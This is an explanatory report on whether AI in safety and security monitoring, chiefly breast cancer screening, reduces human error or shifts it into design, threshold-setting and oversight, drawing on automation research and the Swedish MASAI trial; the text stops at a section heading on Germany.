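# Does AI in safety and security monitoring reduce human error or move it into design and oversight?

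## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Safety and security monitoring means watching a long run of harmless images, signals or objects for the rare one that indicates danger. Radiologists do this with mammograms, air traffic controllers with aircraft, security analysts with computer networks and airport staff with luggage, and all of them sometimes miss it. For decades organisations have used machines to help, first automation that follows fixed rules and more recently artificial intelligence (AI) that learns from examples. Researchers have argued for about as long over whether these machines reduce human error or move it to the people who design, set up and supervise them.

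In breast screening in England, cancers are rare and false alarms outnumber them. In 2024/25 the programme screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or nine for every thousand women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers* (2026). The year before, 68,664 women went for further checks and 16,677 of them had cancer, so about three in four had a false alarm (NHS England, 2025). Neither cancer count includes those that readers missed. Some of these surface later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one.

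Rarity alone seems to cause some of the misses. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the daily work of a hospital screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory sitting, where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12% of them. All six found seven of the fifteen cancers that the clinic had missed, so those seven were visible on the mammograms.

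The case for automation starts from lapses like these. In *Why we still miss breast cancers*, Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues (2026) recommend AI as a second reader because fatigue and distraction do not affect it. They show the mammogram of a 44-year-old woman that a radiologist had read as normal on a particularly busy day. Software marked an area in the right breast, and a biopsy found an invasive cancer. One hand-picked case cannot show how often this happens, but it is plain enough why software could help, since it processes the thousandth image the same way as the first.

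The opposing claim is that AI moves human error into design and oversight. People can still make mistakes when they choose the images the system learns from, set the level at which it raises a flag, or check whether it is wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument of this sort in 1983. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka described the risk of "creating new types of, and different opportunities for, human errors".

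### Kinds of error

Most of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist James Reason, and the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) illustrates it with prescriptions. A doctor who means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg has made a slip, which is a failure to carry out a sound plan. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because the diagnosis was wrong has made a mistake, which is a bad plan carried out as intended. Slips can be as deadly as mistakes. Reason separates slips from lapses, such as forgetting a step, but both are failures of execution, so this report calls them both slips.

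Chotai and colleagues make a similar distinction in radiology between errors of perception, where the reader never registers a visible abnormality, and errors of interpretation, where the reader sees it but judges it harmless. A machine that doesn't tire would most obviously reduce errors of perception. The low-prevalence result doesn't fit neatly into either category, though. Evans and colleagues think that when cancers are rare, readers mainly become less willing to call an ambiguous spot a cancer and quicker to stop looking. This is partly a change in the reader's threshold for reporting a cancer, and machines have such a threshold too.

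Unlike slips and mistakes, which happen at the screen, latent errors happen earlier and elsewhere. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes them as decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff whose damage lies dormant until local circumstances trigger it. The paper cites an analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants in 1983–84, which identified 387 root causes. At least 92% were man-made, but operators had initiated only about 8%.

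In a hospital example from the Institute of Medicine, an infusion pump let a drug flow freely into a patient during heart surgery. The patient recovered. The anaesthetist had only glanced at the set-up, but he was running late from another operation. The nurse who had assembled the pumps was new, and one pump was a slightly different model from those she knew. The two also had no standard checklist. Retraining the nurse would have changed few of these conditions.

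The claim that errors move upstream risks being true whatever happens, because almost any failure can be traced back to a human decision. Reason saw the same danger in his own theory, which compared latent failures to pathogens resident in a body. The comparison would be worthless, he argued, if investigators could identify latent failures only in retrospect, from a particular accident. A fair test has to look for upstream errors before they do harm, or else count the total harm with and without the machine.

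In Skitka's definitions, an omission error is a failure to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it. For example, a doctor might overlook a dangerous drug combination because the prescribing software gave no warning. A commission error is following the aid's advice without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a doctor cancels a needed drug because of a false warning. Both errors are signs of automation bias, the tendency to give a system's output more weight than it deserves. Complacency is the related habit of checking a system too little because it usually works.

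### Three things "shift" can mean

People who say that automation "shifts" error may mean that the harm stays the same and only its cause changes. Suppose a clinic misses three cancers a year because the people reading its scans are tired. It installs software and the readers relax, but the clinic still misses three a year, now because the software was trained on too few images of the type it misses. This is the strongest version of the claim, and if it is true, the software was a waste of money.

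They may instead mean that there are fewer errors and that the remaining ones are of a different kind. Skitka's experiment had this result. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It missed six events and gave wrong advice on another six, and the students knew that it could fail but that their gauges could not. Students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, averaging 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed the wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six. These two kinds of error made up more than half of the roughly eleven errors that an aided student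 made on average.

Whether total errors rise or fall depends on how often the software is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. If the software is right in a share *p* of cases, the change in errors is roughly −0.588*p* + 0.866(1 − *p*), which is a net reduction once *p* passes about 0.6, a low threshold. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious and assumes that people check the software equally hard however reliable it is. If complacency is real, they will check less as the software improves, and each remaining failure will do more damage.

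The last possibility is that only the blame moves. The same cancers go undetected for the same reasons, but the hospital now blames the software or the radiologist who was supposed to supervise it. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) explains the appeal of blaming the radiologist. Blaming individuals is emotionally more satisfying than blaming institutions, it suits managers, and in Britain at least it is legally more convenient. Automation can make it even more convenient, since the person nominally keeps the final decision. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* questions whether "the system advises and the clinician decides" describes what will happen on a busy ward, given the psychological research on automation bias. Blame matters to the people who carry it, but a change in who is blamed is not evidence about the number of errors.

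### Sensitivity, specificity and the operating point

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a person or machine catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that they correctly pass. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,258 readers from the British screening programme with a commercial AI system on a test set of 318 breasts with cancer and 882 without. The average reader recalled 278 of the 318, a sensitivity of 87.5%, and passed 698 of the 882, a specificity of 79.2%. At its developer's recommended setting, the AI recalled 282 and passed 771, a sensitivity of 88.7% and a specificity of 87.4%.

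Those are good figures for the AI, but more than a quarter of the breasts in the test had cancer, and the organisers had picked difficult cases. If the AI's two percentages held for a thousand women, nine of whom had cancer, it would find eight of the nine and raise about 125 false alarms. It should do better on ordinary mammograms. But because cancer is so rare, each percentage point of specificity lost still adds about ten false alarms, which is more than the number of cancers there are to find.

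Sensitivity and specificity depend partly on a choice people make. Most detection systems produce a score, and people choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which the system raises a flag. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. On images from Siemens machines, raising the threshold from 23 to 37 out of 100 cut sensitivity from 90.5% to 87.8% and raised specificity from 76.9% to 87.6%. At the higher threshold, the system failed to flag two more of the 74 cancers and flagged about 1,250 fewer women.

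The researchers chose the threshold using the Youden index, a standard rule that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With 74 cancers among 11,773 mammograms, this rule in effect treats one missed cancer as being as bad as about 158 false alarms. That weighting may be right or far off, but somebody has decided it, and a poor decision here affects every image that follows.

The same study has a clear example of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build or tune a system and the data it processes in use. An executive of the company told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but one of the devices in the Swiss programme was a Philips. With the threshold at 23, the system flagged only 23 of the 35 cancers on the Philips images. A lower threshold chosen for that device raised the count to 27. The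 numbers are small, but the fault lay in the choice of training images and a threshold that suited other machines, not in a mistake by someone at a screen.

### Four jobs and where a machine can enter

Radiologists reading mammograms look for masses, specks of calcium, distortions in the tissue and differences between the two breasts. British readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, which would include about 45 cancers at English detection rates. In many programmes, two people read each mammogram, and disagreements are settled by a further review called arbitration. Cancers that a reader misses may be discovered only after a year or more, if at all.

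Air traffic controllers watch for aircraft that are about to come too close to each other, in the air or on a runway. Their job differs from the radiologist's because they also direct the traffic, so the rare event is usually a breakdown in a plan that they or a colleague made. Reason recounts that researchers have studied control centres, along with nuclear aircraft carriers, as model "high reliability organisations" because serious failures there are so uncommon.

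Security analysts look through alerts and activity records for signs that an intruder has got into a computer network. Intruders study the defences and change tactics to avoid them. Analysts also have far more alerts than they can read, and most are harmless.

Baggage screeners have a few seconds to search each X-ray image for weapons and explosives while a queue waits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists. These are the highest rates reported, so they don't indicate typical performance. A screener who misses a real knife will probably never find out, and so has little chance to learn from the mistake.

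In each of these jobs, a machine can take one of several roles. It can flag, as when the software described in *The message matters* puts a bright marker over a suspicious patch of breast tissue. It can do triage, sorting cases so that people look at the most suspicious first or read the rest less thoroughly. It can serve as a second reader, giving an independent verdict alongside a person's. Or it can act alone. Flagging, triage and second reading count as decision support so long as a person makes the final decision. A triage system that clears low-scoring images without anyone looking at them is acting alone on those images, so no reader can catch what it misses. Human oversight means that people monitor the system and can correct, override or stop it. How much oversight can achieve depends heavily on the machine's role.

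### Rules and learned systems

Much of the evidence from aviation concerns automation that follows rules. A basic conflict alert for controllers projects each aircraft's track forward and sounds when two tracks will pass within a set distance. An engineer can read that rule, work out when it will fail and question the chosen distance. A learned system has no such rule. Its developers show it examples, about six million images for the Swiss study's software, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its scores match the known answers. Errors can come from the choice of examples or from wrong labels, and both are hard to find by inspecting the finished system.

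A rule fails in situations its author did not foresee, while a learned system can fail on images that look ordinary to a person. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a learned system may also keep making confident predictions on unfamiliar input instead of failing safely. Aviation is therefore a poor guide to where an AI system's mistakes will occur, but a decent guide to how people behave beside a machine that is nearly always right, because their behavior depends mainly on what they see the machine do.

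### What each kind of evidence can show

Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether total errors fall, because chance decides which patients get the AI, so the groups are otherwise comparable. They are poor at identifying causes, because a trial can count interval cancers in both groups without showing whether a given miss began with the reader, the threshold or the training data. Few trials are large or long enough to detect a rare, serious failure.

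In reader experiments and simulations, the experimenter knows when the machine is wrong and can measure how many people follow it, but has usually made it wrong far more often than it would be in real use. The participants also know that they are in a study. Evans and colleagues found that readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, which suggests that error rates from any such experiment may not match those in the clinic.

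Audits run a finished system over stored cases and can expose faults in data or settings before they hurt anyone, but they leave out the people who act on its output. Blum and colleagues had to assume that every cancer the software flagged would be found on recall, though in practice a doctor might dismiss the flag.

Accident investigations trace real harm back through design and management in more detail than any experiment does. Because they begin with failures, they cannot show how many accidents the same machine prevented. They are also subject to hindsight bias. The Institute of Medicine notes that knowing the outcome makes things look obvious that were not, and tempts the reviewer to settle on a single cause.

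Surveys record what workers believe about their own skills and tools, and people are unreliable judges of both. Before-and-after studies measure performance directly, but staff, equipment and caseload may also have changed around the time the software arrived.

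## How theory says automation removes errors or moves them

Psychologists and engineers developed most of the arguments on both sides by studying radar operators, pilots and industrial plant operators, before anyone used machine learning. Some of these arguments apply to AI better than others. Simple arithmetic shows which quantities determine whether automation removes errors or moves them.

### The case for automation

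Radar operators in the Second World War began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. To study the problem in the laboratory, the psychologist N. H. Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that their performance also declined after half an hour, and that Mackworth recommended half-hour shifts for such work. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

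The drop in detection over time can be large. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports results from three early laboratories. In one, detection fell from about 85% of signals to about 75%, and in the other two it fell from around 70% to a little over 50%. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance helped Mackworth's observers. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for organisations that respond to missed signals mainly by reminding staff to be careful.

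Researchers still disagree about why observers' performance declines over time. Observers may get worse at telling signals from noise, become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop looking for a while. None of this happens to a machine, whose detection threshold stays where people set it.

It is less certain that the decrement affects people who do such work for a living. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 indexed studies of it, but only four from real workplaces. They added a much larger one, with 360 readers and the mammograms of 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. Readers' sensitivity did not change as they read the mammograms of 200 women in a row, which took most readers more than two hours. The share of women they wanted to recall fell from 4.66% to 3.24% as they went on, so they raised fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two readers worked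 through each batch in opposite orders. Recalls fell for both, so the fall was not due to easier mammograms later in the batch.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* provides some contrary evidence from Norway. It found that detected cancers fell slightly over the first hundred cases, by about 0.2 per thousand women, while false alarms fell much more. But the study left out interval cancers, and radiologists may have put difficult cases aside for later.

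Unlike Mackworth's observers, the English mammogram readers set their own pace and chose when to rest. So the vigilance argument is strongest for jobs where workers can't control when events occur, like watching a radar screen, and rather weak for mammography, where people often invoke it. Software may still help mammogram readers avoid a different problem. Evans and colleagues found that readers miss more cancers when cancers are rare, while a machine's threshold stays the same.

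Another advantage of automation is that engineers who find a design fault can correct it in every copy of the machine. A radiologist who learns of a missed cancer may read more carefully afterwards, but that doesn't stop a colleague in another hospital from making the same slip. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, give an example of one device used across a whole industry. In 1974 Congress required American airliners to carry a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Such crashes then fell sharply in the United States and worldwide, even though pilots complained of frequent false alarms.

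Wiener and Curry also describe a device whose fault nobody corrected in time. Some twin-propeller aircraft have an "autofeather", which turns the blades of a failed engine edge-on to the air during take-off. It is meant to stop the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles, a broken hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on the right engine, which was running normally. The crew then shut down the left engine, the only one still driving the aircraft, and the plane came down in the Pacific and people died. False activations were not unusual on that type of aircraft, so there had been chances to find the fault earlier.

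A fault in the machine stays in every copy until somebody notices, reports and repairs it. To repair a learned system, developers usually have to retrain it on more examples and then check that it has not become worse at something else.

### Bainbridge's ironies

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which investigators attributed partly to operator error, some people called for removing human operators from such systems. In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, Strauch (2017) counts Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) among the works that explained why this would make things worse. Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants that a computer controls until something goes wrong and a person has to take over. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one people would expect.

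Bainbridge observed that designers, who regard operators as unreliable and want to eliminate them, also make errors, and that these can be a major source of trouble in operation. She gave no figures for this. She explained that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because workers report some types of error more readily than others and may disagree about where an error began.

Later figures illustrate her point. In the nuclear reports that Reason cited, operators had initiated only about 8% of the root causes. *Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) collects field data in which operators caused 50–70% of failures in electronic systems of the 1970s, and system administrators caused 42% of failures in one make of fault-tolerant computer in the 1980s. These figures come from different industries and were also counted differently. Reason's source listed every root cause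 of an event, while the computer studies seem to have assigned each failure to one cause. People can therefore select figures to support either the claim that most errors come from operators or the claim that most come from designers.

Designers could make errors and still make fewer than operators do. A designer usually has months to think, colleagues to review the work and a chance to test it, but the operator knows more about the situation. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 that was accelerating for take-off in Denver when its stall warning went off falsely. The crew had a split second to decide, and they believed the warning, braked and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry remark that if the decision had been automatic, it would have been "in the hands of some distant software designer".

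Bainbridge argues that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has designed support for. These tend to be the difficult tasks, and the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong. Operators who controlled a plant by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who must suddenly take over from a computer has had no such preparation. He may also be out of practice, a claim that surveys and before-and-after studies have since examined. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automation.

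How far this applies to AI depends on the machine's role. A radiologist who uses software as a second reader still reads every mammogram. If the software instead clears the plainly normal images, radiologists read only the rest, and their job shrinks to its hardest parts. They would then see fewer normal images to compare unusual ones with, and Bainbridge would expect their judgment to suffer. But cancers would also be more common among the images they saw, and Evans and colleagues' evidence suggests that this should make them miss fewer cancers. We cannot tell from theory which effect is larger.

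Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task." An organisation installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the organisation bought the computer because human judgment was inadequate, that judgment is a poor test of what is acceptable.

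Monitoring is also hard because people cannot watch for a rare failure for long. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log so that they will look at the instruments, but Bainbridge notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

"Impossible" seems too strong for some kinds of checking, because a checker who is worse than the machine overall can still catch some of its errors. For example, a radiologist who misses more cancers than the software does may find several that it misses. The value of the check depends on how much their misses overlap. Bainbridge's objection is stronger when the person cannot form an opinion without the machine or has stopped trying to.

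The psychologist Donald Norman disagreed with her and others about why automation causes trouble. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argues that it does so when it tells people too little about what it is doing. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. Norman suggests that a first officer flying by hand would have remarked much earlier that he was having to correct more and more.

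Norman's best evidence is a crash that can't be blamed on automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft hit the ground on its approach to Cape Cod. The captain was incapacitated and perhaps already dead, but the first officer hadn't noticed because this captain rarely answered him anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacity during simulated approaches, a quarter of the aircraft "crashed". Evidently, a crew member who doesn't respond can be as dangerous as an autopilot that gives no feedback. Norman also points out that airline accident rates had been falling as automation came in, but other things were improving too, so the correlation doesn't show that automation was responsible.

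Norman makes a good case that better design would reduce the harm. But his remedy depends entirely on designers, and he admits that nobody yet knew how to present the right feedback. He and Bainbridge therefore agree that much of the error lies in design, and differ mainly over how far it can be fixed. By his standard, software that puts only a score on a mammogram is not much more informative than the autopilot was.

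A count of human errors also omits what people do to make up for bad design. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes anaesthetic teams whose new monitors did not show blood pressure in a usable way during heart operations. Before each operation, the staff relabelled the channels and rearranged the display, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. An organisation that removes people, or forbids them to depart from procedure, loses these corrections as well as the errors. Hollnagel and Dekker also claim that no system would work without such adjustments. One operating-room study cannot establish that, but it shows why counting only operators' mistakes makes automation look better than it is.

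### Misuse, disuse and attention

Bainbridge mostly worried about people who rely on a machine and cannot step in when it fails. People can also ignore a machine that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, call excessive reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse". Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and ran aground because the crew had not intervened. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

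Telling staff to trust the machine less may reduce misuse, but it will tend to increase disuse. Parasuraman and Riley thought the cause was often an earlier decision by designers or managers. They use "abuse" for automation introduced without due regard for its effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse is a latent error that can encourage both misuse and disuse.

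Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attribute misuse of automation to how people divide their attention. They reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. On this account, complacent workers have shifted their attention from a task that usually runs without them to one that needs them, and they need not be lazy to do so.

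In Young and Stanton's theory, set out in *Attention and automation*, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is too little to do, so the danger is an undemanding job. This is almost the reverse of Parasuraman and Manzey's account. A manager who accepts Parasuraman and Manzey's view would take other tasks away from the person supervising the machine, while one who accepts Young and Stanton's might add some. Both could be right in different places, since a radiologist with a long list and a ringing telephone has far more to do than a guard on a quiet night shift.

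It may also be sensible to check a good machine less. Suppose it fails once in a thousand cases and each check takes a minute. A person would spend nearly 17 hours checking for every failure caught. That time is well spent if the failure is a missed bomb, but not if it is a misfiled form. Judging how much checking is too little requires knowing how often the machine fails and how much harm a failure does.

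Wiener and Curry suggested that a moderately reliable machine might be the worst kind. People expect failures from a machine that often fails and become good at handling them, while a machine that rarely fails leaves them little to handle. A moderately reliable machine seems dependable but still fails often enough to matter. Wiener and Curry offered this as a plausible guess, and the break-even calculation below gives it some support.

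### From operator errors to design errors

On a 2002 slide, *ACME*, the computer scientist David Patterson wrote that automation in computer services shifts some errors from operators to designers, and that design errors are harder to detect, tolerate and fix. He wrote that only some errors shift, so his claim allows the total to fall.

He is probably right about detection. Bainbridge noted that people controlling a process by hand often see the effect of an action within seconds and correct themselves. A badly chosen threshold doesn't produce such quick feedback. Backups also protect poorly against design errors, because a second copy of a faulty program has the same fault, whereas a second radiologist makes partly different mistakes from the first. In one air traffic control failure, an identical backup stopped too.

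Patterson's point about fixing and the argument that engineers can correct a design fault everywhere can both be true, although they seem to conflict, because a repair may be slow and difficult but still last. The harm in the meantime depends greatly on how soon someone looks for the fault. In a hypothetical example, 100 clinics each miss two cancers a year through slips. Software prevents all of these misses, but it has a fault that makes each clinic miss one other cancer a year. If engineers take three years to find and repair the fault, it causes 300 missed cancers, while slips would have caused 600. If the fault instead causes three misses per clinic each year, the total reaches 900, and the clinics will have missed more cancers than they would have without the software until the middle of the fifth year.

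Brown and Patterson had proposed ways to look for latent errors a year earlier. They assumed that hardware, software and people would all fail, and advised engineers to feed realistic test inputs into working systems, expose latent errors before several could combine, and rehearse failures with the operators. They also observed that internet companies were changing their software every week with little testing. This is a risk when every copy can be updated at once, because a bad update reaches them all as quickly as a correction would.

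### When assistance breaks even

In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe designing computer aids for radiologists as balancing gains for some patients against harm to others. Simple arithmetic can express that balance. The numbers in this calculation and the next two are illustrations, not measurements.

Let *a* be the share of real problems that the AI flags. For those problems, the flag raises the person's sensitivity by some amount, the gain. For the rest, the absence of a flag lowers it by some amount, the loss. Assistance increases the number of problems found when

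*a* × gain > (1 − *a*) × loss.

Suppose the gain is 10 percentage points and the loss is 30. The two cancel out when *a* is 75%. Out of 1,000 cancers, the AI then flags 750, and readers find 75 more of these than they would have alone. It fails to flag the other 250, and readers find 75 fewer of those. An AI that flags 80% of cancers would raise overall sensitivity by 2 points, and one that flags 90% would raise it by 6.

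That comparison assumes the loss stays at 30 points, but readers who see the AI fail less often may trust it more and search less carefully when it flags nothing. If the loss doubles to 60 points as the AI improves from 80% to 90%, the benefit to patients rises only from 2 points to 3, even though the AI misses half as many cases. This is the most precise form of the complacency argument, and experiments that deliberately give readers wrong advice can measure the loss.

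The formula also shows a limit to how much harm trust can do. A reader who accepts every flag and finds nothing without one detects exactly the cancers the AI flags. If the reader alone would find 80% of cancers and the AI flags 90%, even this complete dependence raises sensitivity by 10 points. Reliance makes detection worse overall only if the AI is worse than the unaided reader, or if the reader relaxes when there is no flag but still dismisses many correct flags. With the same AI, a reader who stops finding any unflagged cancers must detect about 89% of the flagged ones, up from 80%, to break even. A reader who trusts the AI only partly can therefore do worse than one who trusts it completely.

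The harm is more limited when the cancers that the AI misses are so faint that readers alone would also miss most of them. If readers alone would find only a quarter of these cancers, the loss cannot exceed 25 points. With a gain of 10 points, break-even then falls to 71% or lower. But the formula counts all cancers as equally dangerous and leaves out false alarms. It also averages over readers, some of whom may gain while others lose. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, warn that common assessment methods may miss such effects.

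### Two checkers who miss the same things

Bainbridge doubted that people could usefully check a machine that outperforms them. Suppose a human reader misses 20% of cancers, the software misses 10%, and a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, together they would miss 2% (0.2 × 0.1), compared with 10% for the software alone.

Their misses are unlikely to be independent, because a faint tumour is hard for both. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation coefficient, which is zero when the misses are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, the joint rate is

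0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.036 = 5.6%.

The pair now misses 56 of 1,000 cancers instead of 20. The software misses 100, and the reader catches 44 of those, compared with 80 if their errors were independent. At a correlation of about 0.67, the highest possible with these miss rates, the reader catches none of the cancers the software misses.

Even so, a combined miss rate of 5.6% is better than the reader's 20% or the software's 10% alone. When errors are correlated, multiplying the two miss rates gives an unreliable estimate of the combined rate, but a second checker is still worth having.

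The remedy depends on why radiologists and software tend to miss the same cancers. Some cancers are hard for both to detect in the images, and training may add to the overlap, since software trained on cancers radiologists have found has few examples of the kind they overlook. Radiologists can also miss a cancer because the software did. Having them decide before they see the software's output removes this influence but not the shared difficulty. *Does incorrect computer prompting affect human decision making?* uses models from reliability engineering, the study of how often systems fail. These models require an estimate of how often the human fails when the software has failed, so separate miss rates for the two are not enough. Engineers call the useful difference between two checkers diversity, and Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised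 advisory systems*, apply the idea to people and their software.

### Why most flags are false

Disuse can arise because most alerts are false when the target is rare. Suppose that 8 women in every 1,000 have cancer, close to the 0.82% in whom screening detected it in Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' data. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 94% specificity correctly flags about 7 of the 8. It also flags 6% of the 992 women without cancer, or about 60, so only about one in nine flagged women has cancer.

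The same AI's flags are right more often in a laboratory test where cancer is more common than in the clinic. If half of 1,000 test images show cancer, it flags 450 correctly and 30 wrongly, so 15 out of 16 flags are right. A reader who learns to trust the flags during such a test would trust them too much in the clinic.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms commonly cause disuse of automation, and they often arise because nobody considered how rare the condition was when setting the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Adding more alarms makes this worse. Wiener and Curry report 188 warnings and cautions for the Boeing 707 and 455 for the later 747. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an aid may outperform a person alone only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low.

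One correct flag in nine may be enough, however. Most women whom the English programme recalls do not have cancer either, and doctors do not ignore recalls for that reason. Pilots disliked the false ground warnings, but the device still prevented crashes. The share of false flags that people will tolerate presumably depends on how long a flag takes to check and how bad a miss would be. A marker that a radiologist can dismiss in two seconds is a much smaller burden than an alarm that stops an airport queue.

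A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more cancers. Suppose it lowers the AI's sensitivity to 80% and raises its specificity to 98%. About one flag in four would then be a cancer, so readers would have more reason to take each flag seriously. But with the earlier gain of 10 points and loss of 30, the additional missed cancers would reduce the benefit of assistance from 6 points to 2. Whoever sets the threshold usually doesn't know how large the gain and the loss will be.

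## Trials and field studies of AI in breast cancer screening

A trial counts the cancers that people and software together find and miss, so it does not need to estimate separately the benefit when the software flags something and the harm when it does not. Breast screening has a very large randomised trial of this kind and several large field studies. They provide the best evidence that AI reduces missed findings, and some evidence that people then dismiss some of what it finds.

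### The Swedish trial

In the Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first triaged the examinations by giving each a risk score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that examinations with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores to two. The software also flagged suspicious areas on the images, but a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.

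*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that only one radiologist read each of about 90% of the examinations in the AI group. That works out to roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200. In an interim analysis, the actual reduction in readings was 44%.

In the final results, published in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the sensitivity figures. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group, and 82 more appeared as interval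 cancers over the next two years, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group.

The researchers designed the trial around interval cancers, but its result on these is weaker. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The 12% reduction reported in the news is a difference of 11 women. By the usual formula, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

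The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These categories overlap, so the differences are not three independent pieces of evidence.

The sensitivity result is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial assigned women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, later, or never. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 of 431), so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from these extra detections.

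Patients benefit when screening finds a dangerous cancer one round early, but finding one that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the additional cancers as mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging. The next screening round should help show whether the software found dangerous cancers early, because if it did, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group next time.

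The interval cancer results alone are consistent with even the strongest version of the claim, that automation only moves error, because the same number of misses could have different causes. The extra invasive cancers detected count against it. The AI group also needed little more than half the reading, so the software at least replaced a great deal of human checking without a large increase in missed cancers. It is unclear from the totals how many of the 82 interval cancers had scans that only one person read because the software gave them a low score.

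### A safety net in Germany

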